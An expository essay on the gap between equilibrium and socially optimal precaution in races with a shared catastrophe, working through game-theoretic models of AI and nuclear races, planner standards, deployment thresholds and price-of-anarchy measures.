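# The gap between equilibrium and socially optimal precaution in races with a shared catastrophe

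## What does it mean to say that a race is too reckless?

In some races, trying harder to win raises the chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the winner. Most recent models of such races are about companies or states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, begins with an older case, the nuclear weapons projects of the United States and Germany in 1942. Whichever side got a working bomb first would probably have a decisive advantage in the war, but physicists in both projects worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. Polborn's model also fits smaller rivalries, such as gangs fighting over a city. Each gang gains ground by being more violent than the others, but all of them lose if the violence provokes a government crackdown.

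A race is too reckless when the contestants take less precaution than someone who counted all the losses would choose for them. This definition compares two outcomes, so the level of risk alone cannot show whether a race is too reckless. A race with a 10% chance of catastrophe might be as safe as anyone could sensibly make it, while a race with a 0.1% chance might be far too reckless.

### Contests and precaution

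A contestant is a firm or state that competes for the prize and chooses its own level of precaution. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as several agents competing for one or more prizes through costly actions. The prize may be an office, a patent, a contract or a piece of territory. Every contest needs a rule, called a contest success function, that turns the contestants' efforts into chances of winning. In Polborn's version, a contestant's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power a, divided by the sum of everyone's strengths raised to the same power. The exponent a measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If one of two contestants is twice as strong as the other, it wins two times in three when a is 1, eight times in nine when a is 3, and almost always when a is very large.

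Precaution means anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe but sacrifices speed, strength or money. It could be a smaller bomb, a few more months of testing, or a limit on what an AI system may do by itself. Economists who study accident law usually call it care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident and h for the harm it would do. The social aim is to make x + p(x)h as small as possible. More care is worthwhile as long as another unit of spending prevents more than a unit of expected harm. Beyond that point, more care is wasteful, so the right level of precaution often leaves some risk.

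### An example with two contestants

Suppose that A and B compete for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or reckless. If both are careful, there is no risk of catastrophe. If one or both are reckless, there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize and leave each of them with a loss of 100. If there is no catastrophe, a lone reckless contestant wins for certain, and if both made the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

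The second reckless contestant adds nothing to the risk in this example. This is a simple case of the assumption in Polborn's model that the loosest restrictions anyone chooses set the risk for everybody.

The expected payoff of each choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If both are careful, each has half a chance at 10, which is worth 5. If only A is reckless, A gets the prize 97% of the time and suffers the catastrophe 3% of the time:

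0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7

B has no chance at the prize in that case but still faces the catastrophe, so B's payoff is −0.03 × 100 = −3. If both are reckless, each has an even chance at a prize that survives 97% of the time:

0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85

| A's choice | A's payoff if B is careful | A's payoff if B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | −3 |
| Reckless | 6.7 | 1.85 |

A does better by being reckless whether B is careful (6.7 rather than 5) or reckless (1.85 rather than −3). The same is true for B, so both are reckless and get 1.85 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Their total falls from 10 to 3.7.

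The outcome in which both are reckless is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it. This one has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes by a ranking of four payoffs. A player gets the highest payoff by defecting alone, the second highest when both cooperate, the third when both defect, and the lowest by cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 6.7, 5, 1.85 and −3.

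Economists measure how bad the equilibrium is by comparing it with the choice of a planner, an imagined decision-maker who sets every contestant's precaution to maximise a stated sum of welfare. A planner who counts only the payoffs of A and B would make both careful, for a total of 10. The gap between this joint optimum and the equilibrium is 6.3. The size of the gap depends on whose welfare the planner counts, which may include people outside the race.

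### Two causes

An externality is an effect of a decision on others that the decision-maker does not take into account. Pollution is the standard example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) describes a polluter that weighs its own costs and profits but ignores the costs to those the pollution harms. A race with a shared catastrophe has two externalities, which we can separate by starting with A and B both careful and then making A reckless.

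A's switch raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 3%. If the odds of winning stayed even, this added risk would lower each contestant's expected payoff by 3.15, of which 3 is the expected harm from the catastrophe and 0.15 is the expected loss of the prize. A takes its own loss into account but has no reason to count B's equal loss, which is the hazard externality.

The switch also changes who wins. A's chance of winning rises from one half to certainty, which is worth 4.85 to A after allowing for the 3% risk, and B loses the same amount. This is prize-stealing, the private gain from taking winning chances from a rival, which adds nothing to the total prize. After each side's 3.15 loss from the added risk, A is 1.7 ahead and B is 8 behind. If B then turns reckless too, the risk doesn't change and B regains its 4.85.

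*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) separates the same two forces in a model of competing AI companies, using the term "business stealing" for prize-stealing. In the small example, prize-stealing is the only motive for recklessness. If a coin toss always decided the winner, A would lose 3.15 by being reckless and gain nothing. But when precaution costs money, the hazard externality can cause harm even without prize-stealing. Suppose a coin toss still decides the winner, but A's safety tests cost 4 and B's cost nothing. A skips the tests because doing so saves 4 and loses only 3.15 through the added risk. B also loses 3.15, so together they end up 2.3 worse off.

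Polborn describes restraint as both a public good for the contestants and a handicap in the contest. It is a public good because no contestant can keep the others from benefiting, and one contestant's benefit leaves no less for the others. It is a handicap because a careful contestant lowers its own chances of winning to provide a benefit that everyone receives.

### Why fear of the catastrophe may not help

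Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large catastrophe does not frighten contestants into care, although they, unlike a polluter who lives far from the smoke, would be among the victims. In the right-hand column of the table, B is reckless, and A faces a 3% chance of catastrophe whatever A does. The expected loss of 3 appears in both of A's payoffs, so it does not affect the difference between them. If the loss from a catastrophe were a million instead of 100, recklessness would still beat care by 4.85. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

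In the left-hand column, where B is careful, A's recklessness creates the risk, so A has to weigh it. If each contestant's loss from the catastrophe were more than about 157, A would do better to stay careful as long as B did. Mutual care and mutual recklessness would then both be equilibria. In Polborn's more general model, too, total recklessness is always an equilibrium, and a safer equilibrium may also exist. Tan reaches the stronger conclusion by studying a race already underway, in which the rival accelerates by default. Whether a bigger catastrophe deters anyone therefore depends a good deal on what each contestant expects the other to do.

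The same logic can keep contestants in a race they would rather not have started. Suppose each contestant loses 400 in a catastrophe. If both are reckless, each now expects −7.15. A contestant who switched to being careful alone would expect −12, so both stay reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a comparable result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Once the number of competing firms passes a certain point, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda gave the reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

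### Adding people who do not compete

So far only the contestants, A and B, have had anything to lose. If 1,000 outsiders who do not compete for the prize would also each lose 100 in a catastrophe, then at a risk of 3% their expected loss is 3,000. That is nearly 500 times the contestants' own loss from racing, which is 6.3.

The outsiders don't change anyone's choice, however many there are, because the table lists what A gets and every number in it stays the same.

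This conclusion depends on contestants caring only about their own payoffs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that choose at every date how fast to develop a technology, notes in passing that firms would find it easier to keep to a slower pace if they took any social losses into account. In the example, A gains 1.7 by being reckless when B is careful, while outsiders lose 3,000. That gain would disappear if A gave the outsiders' losses even 0.06% of the weight it gives its own. With two such contestants, mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual recklessness remains one as well, because a contestant whose rival is already reckless adds nothing to the outsiders' danger by being reckless too. Restraint therefore still requires each contestant to trust the other to be careful.

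### Risk, gap and burden

Discussions of dangerous races often run together the level of risk, the gap from the optimum and the question of who bears the loss.

The level of risk is the probability of catastrophe, which is 3% in the example. In Polborn's retelling, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere above roughly three in a million. The figure came out slightly lower and the work continued. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the probability so exactly, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model of fusion. Even with an exact figure, they would not have known whether a little more precaution was worthwhile.

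Whether a race is too reckless depends on the gap between the equilibrium and what a planner would choose. In the example, a planner would choose zero risk, so the gap is 3 percentage points of risk, or 6.3 in the contestants' total payoff. Some researchers prefer to use the ratio between the two outcomes, called the price of anarchy. The risk can be high even when there is no gap. Suppose the technology carried a 3% risk however careful A and B were. Their expected payoffs would total 3.7, as in the reckless equilibrium, but a planner who counted only those payoffs would still go ahead, because abandoning the project would give them a payoff of zero.

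The burden is how much each group loses. With the 1,000 outsiders included, the total expected loss from recklessness is 3,006.3, and 99.8% of it falls on people who had no say. Without the outsiders, the risk is still 3% and the contestants still lose 6.3. An estimate of what the contestants would gain by slowing down together can therefore be a very poor guide to what everyone else would gain.

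The account of prize-stealing comes from the theory of patent races. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that each firm spends more on research than would be best for the firms jointly, because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work on public goods analyzed protection that is only as good as the weakest contribution to it. His conclusions were fairly hopeful, but they became less so when Polborn added a prize for contributing less. The idea of an optimal level of precaution comes from the economics of accident law, which Shavell traces to the legal scholars Calabresi and Posner in the early 1970s.

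## Which planner sets the standard?

In the example with A and B, the planner's choice was easy because mutual care removed the whole risk without reducing the prize, which was best for both the contestants and the outsiders. But precaution usually takes time, which delays profits and cures. The planner's choice then depends on whose gains and losses are counted, so "socially optimal" can mean at least four different things.

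### Four objectives

Suppose N contestants each choose a level of precaution, and let x be the list of their choices. Contestant i's expected payoff is u_i(x). There are also M living outsiders, and outsider j's expected welfare is w_j(x).

| Standard | What the planner maximises |
|---|---|
| Joint optimum | u_1(x) + … + u_N(x) |
| Everyone alive | u_1(x) + … + u_N(x) + w_1(x) + … + w_M(x) |
| All generations | the sum over all future years t of e^(−ρt) × S(t) × n(t) × u(c(t)) |
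| Best enforceable rule | any of these sums, with x limited to a set R |

In the sum for all generations, S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to year t, n(t) is the number of people who would be alive then, and u(c(t)) is the welfare of a person who consumes c(t) that year. All of these can depend on x. The planner discounts later welfare at a yearly rate ρ. R is the set of combinations of precaution that somebody could verify and enforce.

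Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls a standard that counts only existing people "person-affecting" and one that counts all possible future generations "impersonal". Whether a planner accepts a delay can depend on whom the planner counts. Suppose a month's delay would cost the contestants 2 units of profit and spare them 1 unit of expected harm. A planner who counts only the contestants would refuse it. If the delay would also spare living outsiders 50 units of expected harm but do them 30 units of harm by making cures arrive later, a planner who counts everyone alive would accept it, for a net gain of 19. If the harm from later cures were 60 units, that planner would refuse too, although a planner who also counted later generations might still accept.

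### When restraint costs nothing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal version followed in 2016, and several later models start from theirs.

Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precaution affects the risk. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a catastrophe when e = 1.

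Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra chance of winning is worth se, and the total gain is εse/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in N, because its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

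s = μ/(eN),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

Risk can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, where capability matters more than before, the paper's formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees its rival close behind has a reason to cut safety.

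Armstrong and colleagues write down no planner, but we can add one. The payoffs of all N teams sum to

s × [1 + (N − 1)(1 − e)].

The bracket is positive for every e from 0 to 1, so the total is highest at s = 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same payoffs, averaged over the teams, and takes full safety as society's goal. In this model the teams lose nothing as a group by being fully safe. Safety lowers a team's score, but if every team adds the same amount, the same team still wins the same prize. The planner therefore chooses zero risk, and all the equilibrium risk counts as excess.

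Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmity values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a catastrophe to a rival's success. With two teams and e = 2.5, the sum of payoffs becomes −0.5s, so a planner who counted such enmity in full would choose no safety at all. Most people would want the planner to ignore it, but a planner who does so is correcting the contestants' preferences rather than just adding them up.

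### The cost of waiting

The zero-risk standard ignores the harm of delay. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race includes no delay, and full safety is always possible. Bostrom argues that some risk may be worth accepting, because about 170,000 people die every day and a successful superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

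In his simplest calculation, people alive today have on average 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability r, the launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any r below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

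The 97% cutoff applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A planner who can wait has a better option. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay loses at most about 62 million lives, or roughly 0.75% of the people now alive, assuming superintelligence could have saved them all immediately. If only the number of lives matters, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of universal death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. When Bostrom's model includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the danger soon passes, and also when safety hardly improves, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk.

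His planner counts only existing people. He notes that on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction, a result he published in 2003.

### Jones's planner

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in its final form in 2024, sets growth against survival. AI raises consumption per person at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a risk δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c0 to c0 × e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and lets the survivors enjoy their new consumption forever. With n people and a discount rate ρ, the planner chooses T to maximise

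e^(−δT) × (n/ρ) × u(c).

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the loss equals the gain:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

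In his main case, he assumes growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, a figure he says he made up. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the planner keeps using AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

If γ is 1, welfare and the value of a year of life both grow with the logarithm of consumption. For the value of a year of life to rise by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The probability of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so this planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

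If γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10, which is g/δ at a yearly risk of 1%, when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner uses AI for 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total accepted risk is about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so all of these planners stop immediately.

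A race that ended with a 20% chance of extinction would therefore be too cautious for the planner with γ = 1 and far too reckless for the planner with γ = 2, though both apply the same rule to the same technology.

The optimal choice also depends on whose consumption the planner considers. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the American planner stops using AI at once. In a country with half of American consumption and the same tastes, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, and a planner would use AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Jones argues more generally that poorer people would be more willing to gamble on growth.

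In this simple version, population and the discount rate do not appear in the stopping rule. They multiply the loss from extinction and the gain from growth by the same factor, because everyone whose future is at risk would also benefit from growth. Counting later generations therefore doesn't change the rule.

That result doesn't hold in Jones's richer model, where AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and the economy would grow by 2% a year without it. With γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because the value of consumption has a ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer lives are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction, so the ceiling doesn't limit their benefit.

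Putting more weight on the future can then either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption but no change in the death rate, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% (both net of births) cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% is fragile because the lower death rate in this case cuts the planner's effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05% a year, which makes a given stream of welfare worth eleven times as much. In another of Jones's examples, where the number of births each year is fixed and lives become twice as long, the limit is 50%.

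Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he concedes that many people would disagree. His model includes no spending on safety and no race.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, a draft thesis) models a race in which two teams choose how much AI to use and one starts ahead. The winner gets the consumption that its AI produces, and the loser gets a fraction of that amount. With Jones's numbers and γ = 1, the planner again accepts a 33% risk. If the loser gets 70% of the winner's consumption and the leader's head start is worth 1.8 years of AI use, the leader has to keep using AI until the follower no longer finds it worth overtaking. By then the risk is about 75%. Expected welfare is 4.9, compared with 6.7 under the planner and 6 if nobody used AI. The excess risk in this race is about 42 percentage points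 when measured against Jones's planner, compared with about 75 against a zero-risk standard.

### Three thresholds for deployment

Jones asks how long to use a risky technology. Tan asks how valuable it must be before someone deploys it. There are two rivals, and the first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the technology is safe, which has probability q. If it isn't safe, each rival loses D. When the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

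leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

The leader does better by deploying than by letting the rival deploy when V is above I/q. Tan also works out when deploying is better than nobody deploying, both for the leader alone and for the two rivals together. The joint calculation adds the rivals' payoffs, so it counts D twice.

| Threshold | Deploy if V is above | With I = 1, q = 0.9, D = 100 |
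|---|---|---|
| Racing | I/q | 1.1 |
| Privately worthwhile | (I + (1 − q)D)/q | 12.2 |
| Joint optimum | (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q | 23.3 |

If the prize is worth 5, the leader's expected payoff is −6.5 and the follower's is −10. Each would rather lead than follow, so one of them deploys, although both would have been better off if neither had. Tan calls the range of prize values between 1.1 and 12.2 the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 15, deployment earns the leader 2.5 but leaves the two of them 7.5 worse off in total.

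Tan's third proposition, that the suicide region grows with D, is correct, but the paper reverses the sign of the region's width. It subtracts the private threshold from the racing threshold, which gives a negative number that falls as D rises. The correct width is the private threshold minus the racing threshold, or (1 − q)D/q, which is 11.1 in the example and doubles if D doubles.

The joint threshold is also a weaker standard than it looks, because it compares deploying now with never deploying. Suppose the prize is worth 30, which is above the threshold of 23.3. Deploying at once is worth 6 to the pair. Deploying when q reached 0.95 would be worth 17.5, so the planner would wait unless the delay lost the pair more than 11.5. In Tan's model, q rises with research time, but he leaves the best deployment date to later work.

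Tan's planner counts two rivals and nobody else. With N rivals who each lose D, and outsiders who lose a total of L, the same sum gives a threshold of

(I + (1 − q)(ND + L))/q.

With five rivals and no outsiders, the planner's threshold rises from 23.3 to 56.7. With two rivals and 1,000 outsiders who would each lose 100, it rises to about 11,134. It would be higher still if a planner for all generations added future people's losses to L. The racing threshold is 1.1 in every case.

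Outsiders may also gain from a safe deployment. If their gains total G, the planner's threshold falls by G. For example, if each of the 1,000 outsiders gained 12, the planner would want the technology deployed even if the prize were worth nothing to the contestants, but the contestants would still hold back whenever V was below 1.1. A standard that counts outsiders' losses but not their gains therefore makes the race look more reckless than it is.

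### Does the catastrophe cancel out?

The racing threshold does not contain D, which is Tan's cancellation effect in algebraic form. The algebra is right, but it assumes that the follower faces the same risk whatever it does, and that each contestant chooses between leading and following at a single moment, so that someone deploys in any case.

We can relax the second assumption with one more number. Let p be the probability that the rival deploys if you hold back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Holding back is then worth −p(1 − q)D, and deploying is better when V is above

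(I + (1 − p)(1 − q)D)/q.

This threshold equals Tan's racing threshold when p is 1 and his private threshold when p is 0. In the numerical example, where D is 100, it is 6.7 when p is 0.5, 2.2 when p is 0.9 and 1.2 when p is 0.99. The size of the catastrophe affects the threshold unless p is exactly 1, so Tan's racing threshold is a good approximation for a contestant who is nearly sure of its rival only if the catastrophe is not too large. If D is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold at p = 0.99 rises to 12.2.

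Tan accepts something close to this in his discussion of monitoring. He writes that if a contestant could confirm that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, it would go back to asking whether deployment was worthwhile in itself. This is the case where p is 0. His comparison with nuclear deterrence has the same structure. A state that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace, so the harm a war would do raises the threshold for attacking.

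*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier choice, before either side has committed itself. Two countries each pick a careful or an accelerated programme, and if either one accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. As with A and B, that cost affects a country's choice only if its rival is careful. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and that a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. Whatever the rival does, accelerating then adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of coming first, which is worth 3. When c is above 3, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual acceleration.

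In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for a similar reason, and think cooperation is the better strategy. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a model of the race to cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

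Tan's assumption that the rival accelerates by default is a claim about p, and the algebra can't settle it.

The assumption of equal risk is just as important. Tan himself drops it when he considers contestants who think their own technology is safer than their rival's. If your deployment would be safe with probability 0.9 and your rival's with probability 0.8, you gain 0.9V − 1 + 10 more by leading than by following, so you would deploy even for a worthless prize. A larger catastrophe then makes the race faster. If the probabilities are reversed, you deploy only for a prize above 13.75, and a larger catastrophe makes you less willing to deploy. Currie's race is of this second kind. The follower can win only by taking more risk than the leader has taken, and eventually that extra risk makes it give up.

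The comparison between leading and following also changes when contestants can adjust their speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms run a risk of catastrophe whenever the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of a steadily rising level of safety. Among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race, the paper's two main ones are racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are when it is middling, and only pacing is when it is high. A firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to avoid a catastrophe, which it couldn't do if the rival were bound to press on. The paper shows that shared danger can stop a race already underway, but it isn't quite a test of Tan's claim, because its firms lose something different from his (their future profits) and it varies the likelihood of a catastrophe more than its size.

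Tan's result is best read as describing the last moments of a race, when each contestant is sure the other is about to deploy and expects both deployments to be equally dangerous. Before that point, the threat of a bigger catastrophe can deter contestants from deploying.

### What a rule could reach

No real planner can set everyone's precaution directly. Rules are limited to what inspectors can check and contestants will accept, which can greatly reduce the possible improvement. In Gan's model of AI companies, where the planner counts only the companies' own payoffs, the best common limit on research leaves a 6% risk of catastrophe. If the rule may delay AI by no more than 12 months, the best available limit leaves a 47% risk. Measured against the 6%, that rule leaves a gap of 41 percentage points, which no permitted rule could close.

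If there is no enforcer, the set R contains only agreements that the contestants would keep out of self-interest. Abraham and colleagues study countries that choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. The threat of permanent acceleration can also support an agreement, provided each country can tell whether the other is cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* derives limits on the probability of catastrophe that hold for every self-enforcing agreement between its two firms. When the firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

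## How can the size of the gap be measured?

People who agree on the planner can still report very different gaps if they use different units. The most common measure is a ratio, the price of anarchy. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria* for computer networks whose users send traffic without central control. They divided the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest cost a planner could achieve, and called the result the coordination ratio, which was later renamed. They used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to know how much a network could lose if nobody coordinated its users. Earlier researchers had compared the planner's result with the best equilibrium because they were looking for ways to bring selfish users close to the optimum.

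In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest example, two users each have one unit of traffic and pick one of two identical links. If both toss a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently. Half the time they land on the same link, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average. A planner would give each user its own link, for a load of 1. The ratio of the two loads is therefore 1.5, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that it never exceeds 1.5 on two identical links, even with more users.

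A proven limit of this kind is useful because it holds whichever equilibrium comes about. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, point out that if every equilibrium is close to the optimum, controlling people's choices would bring little benefit. Their main illustration is a traffic problem from 1920. One road always takes an hour, and a shorter road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Everyone takes the shorter road because it is never slower, so every trip takes an hour. A planner would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 4/3. It never exceeds 4/3 in a road network of any size, as long as each driver is a tiny part of the traffic and travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

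When we measure payoffs instead of costs, we invert the ratio so that 1 still means no loss. In the race between A and B, the total payoff was 10 when both were careful and 3.7 when both were reckless, so the price of anarchy is 10/3.7, or about 2.7.

### The price of stability

Some games have both a very bad equilibrium and a very good one. The price of stability is the same ratio computed with the best equilibrium. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named the measure in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They imagined a designer who proposes a solution to all the users of a network at once. Each user can accept or defect, so the best proposal that will last is the best equilibrium.

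Suppose ten users all need to connect the same two points. They can use a link that costs 1.1 or a link that costs 10, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all ten are on the expensive link, each pays 1, and anyone who moved alone to the cheap link would pay 1.1. So nobody moves, and the group pays 10 when it could have paid 1.1, which makes the price of anarchy about 9. Sharing the cheap link is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

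The best equilibrium can be worse than this, but Anshelevich and colleagues proved that in cost-sharing networks like this one it never costs more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum, where k is the number of users. For ten users the limit is about 2.9. The proof starts from the planner's network and lets users switch, one at a time, to whatever is cheaper for them. Every switch lowers a quantity called the potential, so the switching eventually stops at an equilibrium. The potential is never less than the cost of the network, and with ten users it starts at no more than about 2.9 times the planner's cost, so the final network can't cost more than that.

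The price of stability measures the loss that would remain if the contestants settled on the best outcome they would all stick to without an enforcer. For A and B it is 2.7, the same as the price of anarchy, because mutual recklessness is their only equilibrium.

### A free-riding example without a prize

Ratios are easier to judge next to other measures of the same gap. Take N contestants who have no prize to win and only a catastrophe to avoid. Contestant i spends x_i on precaution, and X is what all of them spend together. The probability of catastrophe is e^(−X), and a catastrophe costs each contestant 100. Contestant i's expected cost is

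100 × e^(−X) + x_i.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the contestants' total spending on precaution, and each of the N contestants would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Spending slightly more reduces a contestant's own expected loss by 100 × e^(−X) per unit spent, so contestants keep spending until this falls to 1. In equilibrium they spend about 4.6 in total and the risk is 1%, however many of them there are. A planner who counts all N losses keeps spending until N × 100 × e^(−X) = 1, so the equilibrium risk is N times the risk at the joint optimum.

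With three contestants, the equilibrium losses are 3 from expected harm and 4.6 from precaution, for a total of 7.6. At the joint optimum, the losses are 1 from expected harm and 5.7 from precaution, for a total of 6.7. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the optimal total is 1.13. With ten contestants, the totals are 14.6 and 7.9, and the ratio is 1.85.

If the three-contestant example also includes outsiders who would lose 100,000 in total, the contestants' choices don't change, but the expected cost of the equilibrium rises to about 1,008. A planner who counted everyone's losses would spend 11.5 on precaution and cut the risk to about one in 100,000, for a total expected cost of 12.5.

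| Whose losses count | Equilibrium risk | Planner's risk | Probability gap (percentage points) | Welfare loss | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 contestants | 1% | 0.33% | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.13 |
| 10 contestants | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 6.7 | 1.85 |
| 3 contestants and outsiders | 1% | 0.001% | 0.999 | 995 | 80 |

The probability gap is the risk in equilibrium minus the risk under the planner. The welfare loss is the total cost in equilibrium minus the total cost under the planner.

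A gap that is large on one measure can be small on another. Between the second row and the third, the probability gap barely changes, but the welfare loss grows about 150-fold because the losses at stake rise from 1,000 to 100,300. In the first row, the equilibrium risk is three times the planner's, but the cost ratio is only 1.13 because most of the planner's cost is precaution, and the contestants spend less on it. A reader given only one of these two figures might misjudge how far the race is from the optimum.

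Another way to measure the gap is to compare the risk reduction needed to justify the next unit of precaution. A contestant in the example adds precaution only while it reduces risk by at least 1 percentage point per unit. At the joint optimum for three contestants, the threshold is only 0.33 percentage points. When precaution means delay, the corresponding difference is the racing wedge, which Gan uses alongside the probability gap. It is the reduction in hazard that a racing contestant requires before accepting one more month's delay, minus the reduction required at the joint optimum.

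In the free-riding example, the difference at the margin is 0.67 percentage points, the same as the probability gap. The two match here because of the formula e^(−X), which makes the risk removed by a further unit of precaution proportional to the risk that remains. Usually they differ. For example, if no further precaution were possible, the probability gap would be zero even if the contestants were far too reluctant to take more.

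### What theorists have proved about shared protection

Without outsiders, the cost ratio in the free-riding example can't exceed N, the number of contestants. A unit of precaution costs 1. In equilibrium, another unit would save each contestant at most 1, since otherwise someone would buy it. It would therefore save all N of them at most N in total, and later units would save less. Each extra unit the planner buys thus brings a net gain of at most N − 1. The planner's spending on precaution is only part of its total cost, so the equilibrium cost can exceed the planner's total cost by at most N − 1 times that total.

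The ratio can come very close to this limit. Suppose ten contestants would each lose 100 in a catastrophe that is certain unless someone prevents it. Removing the whole risk costs 101, and each unit spent removes an equal share of it. A unit then saves each contestant slightly less than 1, so nobody spends anything. Together they lose 1,000 when they could have prevented the catastrophe for 101, a ratio of about 9.9.

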